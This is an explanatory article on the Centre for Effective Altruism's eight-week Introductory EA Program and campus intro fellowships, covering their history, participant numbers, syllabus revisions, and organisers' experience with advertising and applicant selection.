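# The Introductory EA Program and the university intro fellowship: what it teaches, how it is run and whether it works

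## What the program is and where it came from

The Introductory EA Program is a free eight-week online course on effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) teaches it through weekly readings and small discussion groups. University groups run their own versions for students on campus, which they usually call intro fellowships. For many groups, the fellowship is the main way they gain members.

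Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and the community built around that project. It starts from the idea that some ways of helping do far more good than others for the same money or effort, so it makes sense to compare problems before choosing one to work on. The main broad problems, which people in EA call cause areas, are global health and poverty, animal welfare (especially that of farmed animals), and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples of existential risks are engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Much of the interest in these risks comes from longtermism, the view that making the far future go better should be one of people's main moral aims today.

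CEA is a charity that supports this community. It runs the EA Global conferences and a discussion site called the EA Forum, advises student and city groups, and writes the syllabus that most intro fellowships start from. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA reported 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and operating costs of $21.8 million for the year. At that point it was still part of Effective Ventures, a charity group that had housed several EA organisations, and planned to become independent during 2026.

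### The course in late 2026

The latest round runs from 2 November to 27 December 2026, according to CEA's page *Courses on effective altruism*. Each week, participants spend about two hours on readings, podcasts or videos, then join their cohort for a video call of an hour and a half. A cohort is a fixed group of four to eight people with one facilitator, who leads the discussion and does not lecture. CEA's *Intro to effective altruism* profiles three facilitators: a campaign specialist at an animal advocacy organisation, a campus operations manager and a corporate finance professional.

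Applicants fill in a five-minute form. They must be over 18, have a reliable internet connection and speak English well enough to take part in a discussion. CEA asks for a genuine interest in effective altruism but no prior knowledge of it. CEA sends out decisions the week after the deadline, then sorts accepted applicants into cohorts by availability. The course is free because CEA's donors pay for it, on the reasoning that many participants go on to do more good than they otherwise would have. Graduates can join a Slack workspace of more than 1,400 alumni or apply for the In-Depth EA Program, a second eight-week course that runs on the same dates.

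Sessions are longer than they used to be, and each facilitator has more participants. An older announcement by EA Virtual Programs, CEA's former name for its online courses, describes one-hour discussions in cohorts of three to five, with a new round every month.

Newcomers often find the names confusing. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Introductory fellowship* gives "introductory program", "seminar program" and "scholars program" as alternatives, and describes the typical course as six to ten weeks of readings and discussion in groups of three to ten. The "fellowship" comes with no post or stipend. Harvard's student group called its version the "Arete Fellowship", and some other groups adopted that name. CEA also called its online courses fellowships at first. It switched to "program" in 2021 because the old word suggested something selective and funded, as Yi-Yang Chua and Emma Abele (2021)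 explained to a reader in *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month*. More recently, CEA has replaced "EA Virtual Programs" with "Courses" on its website.

### From Harvard to other campuses

Student groups developed the format before CEA had any online course. Harvard College Effective Altruism had run some kind of fellowship since about 2012. By spring 2018 the fellowship had no central organisation and no orderly set of materials, so the group's board appointed a fellowship chair that summer. The chair archived the old resources, began new ones from scratch and renamed the course Arete, a Greek word for excellence or virtue.

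The new curriculum lasted nine weeks. Each week the fellows read for about an hour, filled in a short form and talked for an hour over dinner. The group also held socials, one-to-one meetings and a giving game, in which participants decide which charity should receive a donation, and asked each fellow to write a blog post. The chair designed the materials for other people to use and included a guide for new groups and a detailed handover document. Discussion leaders needed only a general familiarity with EA and a willingness to learn the curriculum, so a young group could offer the course without an expert.

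In the first academic year, 2018–19, 45 students took the fellowship and 43 finished it, which is a very high completion rate for a voluntary course with weekly homework. About half were still involved in the club at the end of the year. That estimate is less reliable because the organisers made it themselves, soon after the spring cohort had finished, and counted people with "varying degrees of activity".

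The fellowship was the main source of members for Harvard's group, and many of the spring applicants had heard about it from friends who took it in the autumn. Within two semesters, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford, Houston, North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva had adopted it, and at least seven more in the United States and Canada planned to start in the autumn of 2019. Yale's group already had its own fellowship and worked with Harvard's group, so the format did not come from Arete alone.

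### How the course moved online, and who started it

When the pandemic moved these courses onto video calls in 2020, a cohort no longer had to come from one campus. That summer Yale's group ran its fellowship online with organisers from McGill and Northeastern, where EA groups were new. Fifteen students took part. One of the organisers wrote in the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* that the course would ideally recruit members for the two young groups and give them practice at running one. In the Philippines, a student group called EA Blue held an online fellowship from October to December, modelled on those of Stanford, Harvard and EA Philippines.

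Two larger groups opened fellowships to people anywhere in the world, which led to CEA's program. Stanford's group opened its intro fellowship, and Oxford's opened its more advanced In-Depth Fellowship. According to *CEA's 2020 annual review* (2020), Stanford had 195 people in its intro fellowships that year, including members of other groups and leaders from Berkeley and UCLA. Across all the groups CEA knew of, 184 people took an intro fellowship over the summer, and CEA expected about 430 more in the autumn.

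By then CEA had already revised the intro curriculum, was testing the new version with about 200 students at six universities, and had trained 36 organisers who were about to run fellowships. In January 2021, *CEA update* (Max Dalton, 2021) announced that CEA had drafted a website where the public could join online fellowships led by group organisers. CEA would pilot the idea with Emma Abele, who ran the EA group at Brown University on a CEA grant. The aim was to save organisers time, since they named lack of time as their bottleneck more often than anything else. They could send members to a shared online course and focus their own efforts on events that took less work.

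Abele launched EA Virtual Programs in the first quarter of 2021 as a contractor for CEA. *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) reports that more than 600 participants and 100 facilitators took part that quarter. According to the update, volunteer facilitators and fellowship organisers carried out the work, while CEA supplied the curriculum and general support. In the same quarter, CEA put the intro readings on the EA Forum. A later collection there, the EA Handbook, now also serves as the standard syllabus.

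EA Virtual Programs was a CEA project from its launch, and CEA did not take it over from a separate student organisation. Chua and Abele trace its beginnings to 2020, when they were helping the Stanford and Oxford groups with the online fellowships that later turned into the program. CEA was also involved at that stage. According to its update for the second quarter of 2021, it ran the intro fellowship of late 2020 in collaboration with Stanford's group. The student groups contributed the format and the first rounds open to everyone.

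The program has moved between teams at CEA. It began in the Groups team, which supports local organisers. Abele brought in Chua for operations in the spring of 2021, and by early 2022 Chua and the program had moved to the Online team, according to the *CEA Groups Q4 21 and Q1 22 update* (2022). At the end of 2022, CEA was again reporting on the program under Groups. It now belongs to a separate Courses team, for which CEA lists Jamie Harris as project lead. That team also runs a four-day online career bootcamp for professionals, which CEA developed in 2025. In *Growing requires growth* (2026), Jessica McCurdy, the director who oversaw the Courses, Groups and Online teams, announced a decision to leave CEA, which was looking for a successor to run those teams and its events work.

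### What it does for university groups

A student at a university with no EA group can take CEA's online course. Some go on to start a group. One commenter on Chua and Abele's announcement had done so, and recommended advertising the course to anyone struggling to find enough interested people on campus.

Groups that run their own fellowship can use the online course as overflow. When an organiser who expected more good applicants than the group's in-person cohorts could hold asked about this, Chua advised sending the extra students to the online program and having them write on the application form that they wanted a cohort with others from their university. CEA's *EA Virtual Program Facilitator Sign Up* form also lets facilitators request participants from a particular university, city or country, though CEA does not guarantee a match. A campus group can therefore supply the students and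 even the facilitator, and leave the rest of the administration to CEA. Since late 2022, CEA has also helped online participants connect with groups. It added a list of EA groups to the exit survey so that participants could share their details with any group they chose, and in one October week more than 100 people were put in touch with groups.

An online fellowship can also start a group where none exists, and the best-documented case is Georgetown University in early 2021. CEA wanted a group there and arranged for Yale's organisers to run an online intro fellowship for Georgetown students. It looked for likely participants through local community members, its own records and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. A professor CEA had approached advertised the fellowship to a class, which brought about five more sign-ups just before the deadline. Fifteen students took part. During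 the course, ten of them, including a former student body president, said they would like to help the group grow, and three were interested in leading it. By the next quarter CEA counted 14 fellows, seven of them keen to help organise. That autumn Georgetown was one of seven universities in the pilot of CEA's University Groups Accelerator Program, which coaches new organisers through their first months. Georgia Tech, where Abele had used EA Virtual Programs to help start a group, was also in the pilot.

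At Georgetown, a single small cohort was enough to found a group, but filling it took a lot of work. CEA did not make the method routine. It had depended on students being willing to join an online fellowship, and they were more willing while most of university life was online. CEA gave priority to supporting the many students elsewhere who already wanted to start groups.

### How many people take it

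CEA has published figures for most years since the launch, but it has changed what it counts. The 2021 figures come from the 2022 Groups update, the 2022 figure from CEA's review of that year, the 2023 figure from *CEA: still doing CEA things* (2023), and the last two from CEA's growth report, *CEA is growing again*.

| Year | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,553 | People starting any online course; 845 of them started the introductory one |
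| 2022 | About 2,500 | People taking part in any online course |
| 2023 | 622 | Participants in any online course, up to the May cohort only |
| 2024 | 561 | Graduates of any online course |
| 2025 | 769 | Graduates of any online course |

Only the 2021 count separates the introductory course from the others, and sources differ slightly even for that year. Chua and Abele report 959 participants for the first half of 2021, while CEA's later table adds up to 1,010. The current course page gives a total of "3000+ learners", which is smaller than the 2021 and 2022 figures combined. That total may be out of date, or it may leave out the other courses or the people who dropped out.

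The number of people starting the introductory course fell from 302 in the first quarter of 2021 to 151 in the last. CEA suggested this was because the launch had met pent-up demand and students went back to in-person fellowships once they could. In 2022, CEA chose to put less effort into attracting newcomers because it thought EA was already growing about as fast as was healthy.

The career bootcamp had 137 graduates in its first year, according to CEA's job advertisement for a *Career Bootcamp Lead*. If the total includes them, they account for well over half of the 37% rise in graduates between 2024 and 2025. It is also unclear whether the courses had regained their former size. In 2021, about 67% of participants attended at least seven of the eight sessions. At that rate, 769 graduates would mean that roughly 1,150 people started, less than half the number who took part in 2022.

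More people take the course on campus than online through CEA. CEA estimates that about 1,500 people started an in-person intro fellowship in 2021, 718 of them in the third quarter, compared with 845 who started online. In 2025 CEA counted about 700 graduates of intro fellowships at groups in its general support scheme and another 235 at the universities in a more intensive pilot. That count excludes groups outside those two schemes.

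## Choosing what to teach: the eight sessions and their revisions

CEA's standard syllabus has had the same eight sessions since August 2022, when CEA merged its fellowship readings with the EA Handbook to make the handbook's fourth edition. CEA made small edits in April 2024. The introduction, *About this handbook* (Dalton, 2022), puts principles and thinking tools first, the arguments for particular causes second, and participants' own plans last. Each session has core readings, usually an exercise, and a longer list of optional material.

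*Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!* (Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team, 2022) asked EA Forum readers for criticism, and several of the objections they raised still apply to the current syllabus.

### Principles, poverty and animals

Session one, "The effectiveness mindset", starts from the idea that people have limited time and money, so anyone who wants to help should look for the options that help the most. The main thinking tool is scope sensitivity, which means giving weight to numbers, so that saving ten lives matters more than saving one. In the core reading "On Caring", Nate Soares argues that feelings don't scale with the numbers. Participants also watch a talk by Julia Galef on the "scout mindset", the habit of trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already thinks.

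Another core reading, "Four Ideas You Already Agree With", tries to show that most people are committed to EA without knowing it. The four ideas are that helping others is important, that people are equal, that helping more is better than helping less, and that resources are limited. In a comment on the 2022 announcement, the philosopher Stefan Schubert objected that even if EA follows from these ideas, a reader may hold other beliefs that override them, such as a special obligation to a particular group or a strong attachment to one cause. He is right about the logic. Nobody from CEA answered the comment, and the article is still on the core list in *1. The effectiveness mindset*. A facilitator can still use it for a good discussion by asking participants which of their other beliefs they would put ahead of the four ideas.

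Session two, "Differences in impact", covers global health and poverty. Its claim is that people rarely realise how much more good some ways of helping do than others. Participants read data on poverty and disease from Our World in Data, and "Giving 101" by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for outstanding giving opportunities in global health. The session also teaches the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities. It gives a usable answer and shows which guess most needs checking.

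The exercise puts this into practice. Participants estimate their lifetime income and work out what a tenth of it could achieve at each of three GiveWell charities. For the price of saving a life, William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, cited GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 at its top charities on a podcast in March 2026, according to Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work*. Take a graduate who earns an average of $60,000 a year for 40 years:

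- Lifetime income: $60,000 × 40 = $2.4 million
- A tenth of that: $240,000
- Lives saved: $240,000 ÷ $5,000 = 48

That is about one life every ten months for a whole career. Halving the income or doubling the cost per life gives 24 lives, which is still striking, so the exercise tends to work. In the second part, participants imagine having $1,000 to give to just one charity. At the same cost per life, $1,000 saves a fifth of a life on average, so they have to compare probabilities and different kinds of benefit.

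The result depends on GiveWell's price staying the same for 40 years and for every extra dollar, which participants can't check in 20 minutes. In 2022 a forum user, MathiasKB, complained more broadly that the core readings mostly repeat that some charities are better than others, with little explanation of why, and that newcomers could leave "waay overconfident". MathiasKB added that someone with experience of the aid sector might conclude that people in EA know very little about poverty, and suggested having participants read two randomised trials of vaccine distribution in southern India, then predict the result of a trial in the north.

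CEA did not reply to that comment either. Its optional list for the session does include good correctives, among them a checklist of ways cost-effectiveness estimates mislead and an essay arguing that charities usually don't differ astronomically. The 2024 edits added an Our World in Data page and introduced thinking on the margin, which means asking what the next dollar would do rather than what the average dollar has done. In the current list for *2. Differences in impact*, participants get more data than in 2022 but still don't have to evaluate a trial. An organiser who shares the worry could move the checklist into the core readings.

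Session three, "Radical empathy", is about who matters morally. It teaches that where someone lives, when they live and what species they belong to should affect how much they matter only if those facts are morally relevant. Participants read an excerpt from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, then a report on animal welfare by Founders Pledge. For the exercise, they write a letter to an imagined friend from the past who is complicit, without malice, in something like slavery, and try to change that person's mind. The natural next question is what someone from the future would write to us. Philosophers who deny that animals have moral standing, or give them a lower one, appear only on the optional list.

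In 2022 this session also introduced expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, so on this measure it beats saving five for certain. CEA has since moved the topic to session four, but its course page still lists it under week three. Groups that copy their publicity from that page should check it against the readings.

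### Existential risk and the long term

Session four, *Our final century?*, argues that humanity faces a real chance of destroying its own future and spends very little to prevent it. The worked example is an engineered pandemic worse than COVID-19. The session's core list includes a chapter of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a set of concrete biosecurity projects. Participants also learn about crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that could overturn a whole plan if true.

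The 2022 version of the session also taught the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework, which CEA moved to session two in 2024. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, and the career charity 80,000 Hours later turned it into a product of three terms:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

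The first term is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The middle units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving 1% of a problem would save 1,000 lives, a 10% rise in spending would solve that 1%, and $5 million would raise spending by 10%. Each extra $5,000 then saves one life. The usual criticism is that anyone who can fill in all three terms already knows the cost-effectiveness and doesn't need to split it up. The framework is more useful as a rough checklist for problems where nobody has those numbers.

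Session five, "What could the future hold? And why care?", covers longtermism and forecasting. Participants read the first chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and work through two thought experiments. In the first, they say whether they would save 100 people today by burying toxic waste that will kill thousands in 200 years. In the second, they say whether they would be less pleased with a life-saving donation if an error delayed it by five years, so that it saved a child who hadn't been born when they gave. They then spend half an hour with an app that trains calibration. When a well-calibrated person calls claims 60% likely, about 60% of them turn out to be true.

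The critical reading on longtermism is Denise Melchin's "Why I am probably not a longtermist". The best-known complaint about that choice came from Melchin, who was "a bit appalled" that the movement had nothing better to offer newcomers. The post described some personal disagreements, and Melchin had never meant it as a strong case against longtermism. A strong case would need to argue from several value systems and deal with the evidence on how causes compare. Dalton mostly agreed, and said CEA had asked around but had not found enough high-quality criticism written from an EA perspective.

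That last condition may have been part of the problem, since critics outside EA had also written about longtermism. Four years later, Melchin's post is still the only core reading in *5. What could the future hold?* that argues against longtermism. A newcomer who finds this short personal essay unconvincing could easily conclude that the case against longtermism is weak. This is probably the easiest fault in the syllabus for a group to fix.

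### The AI session

Session six has changed the most. Its claim is that transformative AI may arrive this century, make many important decisions for people and speed up change, and that society is not ready. *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's document version of the syllabus, lists the 2022 readings, and a mid-2026 copy of *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the later ones.

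| Topic | Core readings in 2022 | Core readings in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why worry | "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" (Vox, 2018); "Why AI alignment could be hard" | The same Vox article; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023) |
| When | "AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the 'Experts,' Stand" | Our World in Data on what AI experts expect (2023) |
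| What to do | Overview of AI governance; review of AI safety research careers; part of an 80,000 Hours problem profile | The same governance overview and 80,000 Hours profile |
| Thinking tool | Bayes' rule, with three readings | None |
| Suffering risks | One talk | The same talk |

Bayes' rule is a way to work out how far to change a belief given new evidence. You multiply your starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If you give a claim a 20% chance, your odds are 1 to 4. Evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. CEA taught the rule in this session because, according to the older version of the page, *6. Smarter than us*, it helps with AI and with hard questions in general. Dropping it shortened a crowded session, but left the most disputed topic in the course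 without its own thinking tool.

The Vox article came out four years before ChatGPT, and its picture of what AI can do is badly out of date. It still works as an introduction because its central worry, that a capable system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, doesn't depend on any particular model. The 2023 paper, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, is a clear improvement. But it replaced Ajeya Cotra's "Why AI alignment could be hard", the one core reading that explained how ordinary training could produce a system with the wrong aims. Cotra's essay is now on the optional list, *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (EA Handbook, 2022).

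The material on AI timelines is the most out of date. CEA's opening line, that transformative AI "may well be developed this century", has not changed since 2022, and the newest reading on timelines is three years old. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) include "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which has a similar timetable. They also include a piece in which Ege Erdil argues that the change will take decades. None of these is a core reading in the handbook, so a participant who has followed the news may well know more about the current debate than the syllabus covers. The governance overview dates from early 2022, before most of today's AI laws and institutions existed. Organisers should expect to replace the timelines and governance readings every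 year.

### Criticism and next steps

Session seven, "What do you think?", covers participants' doubts about EA. CEA opens it with a quotation from two critics, Ken Berger and Robert Penna, who present EA as a good idea in the hands of zealots. Participants practise forming an independent impression, which means working out what they would believe from the arguments alone, even if they then defer to experts when they act. The session's main critique in 2022 was Michael Nielsen's "Notes on Effective Altruism". In the exercise, participants write the strongest case against a surprising idea they have come to accept, then the strongest case for one they reject. The optional list, *More to explore on 'What do you think?'* (EA Handbook, 2022), includes both criticism and replies to critics.

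Session eight, "Putting it into practice", turns to careers and donations. Its main claim is that participants probably aren't ready to change career yet and should start by testing a few uncertainties. In the exercise, participants list the problems they find most pressing, their biggest doubts about that list, and what they could do in the next few weeks to resolve those doubts. The core readings include a summary of 80,000 Hours' career advice and "You have more than one goal, and that's fine", which is about not letting EA take over one's life. The longest reading is Karnofsky's guide to careers "for longtermists", an odd choice for a closing session meant to serve people who care about any of the causes. CEA explained in a 2022 footnote that the advice may apply more broadly.

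### Earlier editions and the balance of causes

The *EA Handbook* began as a collection of essays edited by Ryan Carey, with sections on evaluating charities, choosing a career and choosing a cause. In one of the career essays, MacAskill advised readers to work on Wall Street so they could give more away. The essay on preventing human extinction was one among many. CEA produced a second edition in 2018. Readers objected that it gave far more space to the long-term future, especially AI, than to global health or animals, and CEA later called this a mistake.

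The next edition had eight parts with exercises. *The Effectiveness Mindset* explained that readers could start with MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, which CEA offered to send them free. The edition also had a chapter of criticism, *What Might We Be Missing?*, whose essential readings included "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment against relying on expected value when probabilities are tiny. That reading is now optional.

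The fellowship syllabus was separate at that point. It covered longtermism before existential risk, and week seven was about making more accurate judgements. The 2022 rewrite merged the two syllabuses, put existential risk before longtermism and made criticism the topic of week seven. The new order has the practical advantage that participants meet the case for preventing pandemics before they're asked to accept a view about future generations, so they can agree with the first and reject the second.

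CEA did the rewrite in two months. Dalton and Lizka Vaintrob revised the old curriculum and took comments from group organisers and facilitators. About 15 other people from all the main cause areas, including critics of earlier editions, then reviewed it. CEA also interviewed experienced facilitators and piloted the new version with one small online cohort. Vaidehi Agarwalla, commenting on the announcement, worried that organisers are not typical of the people they teach, and that a syllabus designed for student groups might suit older readers less well. Jesse Rothman of CEA accepted the concern and promised to gather feedback more widely.

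By Dalton and colleagues' "very" rough count, half of the content covers principles, 30% longtermism and existential risk, 10% animal welfare, and 10% global health. Dalton gave three reasons for this split. The most important was to explain each area well, since AI takes longer to explain than bednets. The second was to reflect the views of people with long experience of EA. Dalton gave weight to founders, highly engaged members and experts on comparing causes, but not much to EA survey respondents as a whole. By Dalton's rough research, each of those groups would on average give more than 60% of EA's future resources to longtermist causes. The third was to avoid leaning so far that newcomers could "read the room" and infer what they were meant to believe. Dalton conceded that the split still carried this risk, and hoped that session seven and the criticism in each optional list would reduce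 it.

If the half on principles is excluded, longtermism gets 60% of the remaining time, very close to Dalton's estimate of what committed members want. Basing the balance on those members' views is circular, because the course shapes who becomes highly engaged, and their views are then used to justify the course. But a syllabus that gave each cause equal time would mislead newcomers about what the people they are joining work on. Global health also gets slightly more time than the stated figures show, because sessions one and two use it to illustrate the general principles. An organiser who wants a different balance has good reasons to choose one, and should tell participants what the wider community prioritises.

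### The 2024 update

A year after the rewrite, *Request for public input* (MvK, McCurdy and McGurk, 2023) invited suggestions for another. It ruled out a fundamental change to how the handbook represents different causes, so the dispute over balance was outside the scope of the revision. CEA ran an open survey, interviewed earlier editors and highly rated facilitators, looked at reading times and participants' feedback, and asked experts for newer readings on a few topics.

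The revision Cian M announced for CEA in April 2024 contained fewer edits than the team had expected. Most people were fairly happy with the content, and the changes they requested sometimes conflicted. Some dated material had no lasting replacement. For example, a reading on the American executive order on AI would have needed constant updating. That caution looks right, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cian M was less sure about the rest, thought another editor might have changed more, and said CEA might return to it later that year.

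Most of the changes evened out reading times or moved topics to sessions where they fitted better. The most pointed change followed the collapse of FTX in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors. In session seven, CEA removed some critiques of EA's free spending, which made little sense once the money was gone, and added readings on naive consequentialism, the mistake of breaking ordinary moral rules on the basis of a quick calculation that the results will be better.

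CEA does not seem to have made a large revision since. In mid-2026 the session titles and most of the readings were unchanged. *We're revamping the Intro Fellowship!* (Jemima, 2025) is an April Fools' joke in which the course becomes a six-month group hike without readings. It parodies familiar complaints that the syllabus is old, that people skip the readings, and that the course has no immediate impact.

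### Using the standard syllabus or writing one

The standard syllabus saves a new organiser weeks of work. Facilitators have tested it, it comes with a discussion guide, and most of the people a group might ask for advice already know it. It also makes the course less likely to be skewed by the organiser's own interests. Someone who cares mostly about AI and writes a course alone will probably cover a less balanced set of topics than CEA does. One law-focused reading group, for example, kept the eight-week format and included topics such as animal law and AI regulation, but its timetable has no week on criticism of EA.

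The main reason for a group to write its own curriculum is the faults already described in the standard one, which CEA has known about since 2022 and has not fixed. Writing its own also lets a group choose examples that fit its members. Nobody has compared the two approaches in a trial, so groups have to rely on judgement.

Few groups need to choose only one or the other. CEA suggests starting from its version and making changes deliberately, offers an editable document, and publishes its introduction under a licence that allows reuse with credit. The student group at Williams College follows the standard sessions "more or less", according to its *Introductory fellowship* page. EA Hong Kong's *Week 2 Differences in Impact* keeps CEA's title and exercise but puts the scout mindset in the same week as Fermi estimates. An organiser with only a day to spare would probably do best to replace the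 AI readings on timing and governance, find a stronger critic of longtermism, and give session two an exercise on evaluating a trial.

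## Running a fellowship from first advert to last session

An organiser with a syllabus still needs students, facilitators and a timetable. CEA has guides to most of the steps in running a fellowship, and its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* offers new organisers a mentor, a sample plan for their first semester and a workshop on running their first one. Most other advice comes from student groups that wrote up what they tried. These groups typically had a few dozen participants and no comparison group, so their reports are more useful for ideas than as evidence of what works.

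### Advertising

CEA's outreach handbook ranks methods by applicants per hour of organiser time. The activities fair comes first, followed by emails through academic departments, posts in group chats and personal invitations to friends. The ranking is based on anecdotes from American and British groups. Many groups in CEA's guide to mailing lists instead say that departmental emails work best. For these emails, the organiser asks a staff member in each department to forward a message explaining how EA relates to that subject. CEA suggests contacting 15 to 40 majors about two weeks before an event and following up on unanswered emails after three to five days.

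Brown EA, the student group at Brown University, kept unusually good records. It received 89 applications in the summer, 31 in the autumn and 47 in the spring, probably of 2020–21. Four channels accounted for most of them:

| How applicants heard | Share | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Daily university email | 38% | Ran a notice twice a week for a month before the deadline |
| Activities fair | 20% | Took names at a stall, then wrote to each student personally |
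| Facebook | 17% | Posted in class and department groups |
| Friends | 15% | Very little |

The best channel was a daily email that reached every student. It cost almost nothing, but few universities have one. In the summer Brown's organisers also wrote to about a hundred student groups, and about ten passed the message on. They estimated that this raised summer applications by 20%, or about 15 people, but they stopped because it was spammy and bad for the group's reputation. Even without those 15, summer brought in more than twice as many applications as autumn.

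Two other ideas did badly. The organisers asked 30 professors for two minutes of a lecture; five agreed, which led to three applications. A CEA staff member, though, thought one professor's talk might have brought in five to ten of Georgetown's 15 or so sign-ups. Brown also offered a sticker for referring a friend and a mug for referring the most. Only six people submitted a name, and the organisers thought those six would probably have told their friends anyway.

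Paid adverts can be cheap. The group at the University of the Philippines Diliman had only a handful of applicants halfway through a three-week sign-up period, according to its president, Shen Javier (2021). It spent about $20 on Facebook adverts, which reached 10 of the eventual 42 applicants. Seven of those ten finished the course, at a cost of less than $3 each. An introductory talk with 33 attendees also led to seven graduates. *Your first event* reports that some groups told CEA that holding an introductory event first reduced dropouts.

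### Running it in the summer

Most fellowships run in term time, when they compete with coursework and other clubs. An online summer course can reach new students before they arrive. Yale's group ran one in 2021 and advertised it at Yale's weekend for admitted students, where more than 50 people came to the group's sessions and 36 left their contact details. Fifteen people took the course, 11 of them about to start their first year.

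Twelve people finished the summer course, and six of them (50%) stayed involved with the group, compared with four of the 17 (24%) who finished the spring 2021 course. These numbers are tiny. If both groups had been equally likely to stay, the summer group would still have come out ahead by this much about one time in seven. The summer group also included many first-years, who had no other commitments yet. Four of them led cohorts that autumn, while nobody from the spring course ever did.

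Yale's earlier summer course had even better results. Ten of the 12 participants, who came from Yale, McGill and Northeastern, joined their group's board, while a normal Yale fellowship produced two or three board members. But this was the first summer of the pandemic, when students had little else to do, and two of the three groups were new.

Yale ran another summer round in 2025. Sarah Bluhm (2026) writes in *College students* that the group began the academic year noticeably stronger than many others, with regular attendance at weekly meetings and a few summer participants on its board. Bluhm, who works at NEST and promotes summer courses, gives no retention figures. Harvard, Brown and MIT were among the universities trying the model in 2026. By late May, Princeton's group had over 130 sign-ups and 10 facilitators for 14 cohorts.

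Running the fellowship in summer clearly seems to attract more applicants. The evidence that they stay longer is weaker, but a group that isn't busy in July has little to lose by trying it. Bluhm recommends finding the official and unofficial group chats that incoming students use, and recruiting alumni or professionals as facilitators.

### Applications and selection

Groups can take everyone who applies, set a minimum standard, or pick the best applicants. Yale's group was one of the few that recommended picking the best applicants. Its *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* argues that a small, keen cohort has better attendance, that people take a place more seriously when someone else missed out on it, and that a small course needs only a few good facilitators.

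That summer, 80 people applied for 16 places. Four organisers scored the forms with names hidden, then invited 44 people to interview. They looked for altruism, a drive to do as much good as possible, openness to changing career or donating, open-mindedness, enthusiasm, being new to EA, and likely contribution to discussions. To test open-mindedness, they asked applicants to argue for and against something they believed.

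Choosing a cohort took Yale about 39 organiser hours. The first scoring meeting lasted 3.8 hours, the second about one, and some 40 interviews took at least half an hour each. By comparison, leading a cohort for eight weeks takes about 28 hours, at CEA's current figures of two hours of preparation and an hour and a half of discussion a week.

In January 2021, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside checked whether interview scores had predicted fellows' later engagement, after noticing that a couple of people who barely got in had become extremely involved. Their study, *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive of Eventual Engagement*, covers four rounds with at most 17 fellows each. They ranked the fellows in each round by total interview score and again by later engagement. For engagement, becoming the group's president ranked highest, followed by joining the executive team.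 Facilitating ranked lower, then attending a few events, and dropping out for good ranked last.

McCurdy and Woodside compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In reply to a comment, they also gave 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly which true values of rho are compatible with the data.

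| Round | People interviewed | Rho | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.5 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant, and two were negative. But the confidence intervals were very wide, so the scores could have been moderately useful without the study detecting it.

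The study also covers only people Yale admitted. The commenter David Moss pointed out that if a group takes only high scorers, their scores may be too similar to predict much. Another commenter compared this to basketball, where height does little to predict pay among professionals, yet teams are right to pick tall players. The organisers replied that in the two spring rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They couldn't just add the rejected applicants to the analysis, because the course is meant to make people more engaged. They knew of only about three rejected applicants who became involved, and all of them had reapplied and taken the course.

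The engagement measure favours people who like running things, and it misses anyone who took EA seriously but didn't get on with Yale's group.

McCurdy and Woodside added a note to the retrospective withdrawing their earlier advice. For spring 2021 they kept the form and interview but planned to admit everyone who completed both, could commit the time and didn't say anything flatly opposed to EA. With six facilitators, they had room for 30 fellows. Anyone who met the baseline but couldn't be given a place for lack of room would be guaranteed one later if they reapplied. They left open a return to selection if a new checklist predicted engagement better. The change was reasonable, since the old process took a lot of work and they had seen no sign in two years that it helped.

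t was a reasonable change, since the old process was expensive and two years of use had produced no sign that it helped.

The EA group at the London School of Economics then checked whether its own scores had predicted how applicants did on the course. It had interviewed applicants in groups of four to six, who spent about an hour discussing an article, a Fermi estimate and a difficult trade-off. Total scores did not predict engagement, and most of the written criteria did not predict overall performance, but interview scores did predict the quality of people's contributions to discussion. The sample was small, but a group that has to turn people away would probably do better to hold a trial discussion than to score essays.

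Some organisers use a long application form so that only keen people apply. But the keenest applicants might have become involved anyway, and busy people give up. One commenter on the Yale study had lengthened a form after trouble with dropouts, then decided to shorten it again. Javier's group accepted everyone who finished the form and interview, and 28 of its 36 participants completed the course, though they only had to attend six of the ten weeks.

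### Cohorts and facilitators

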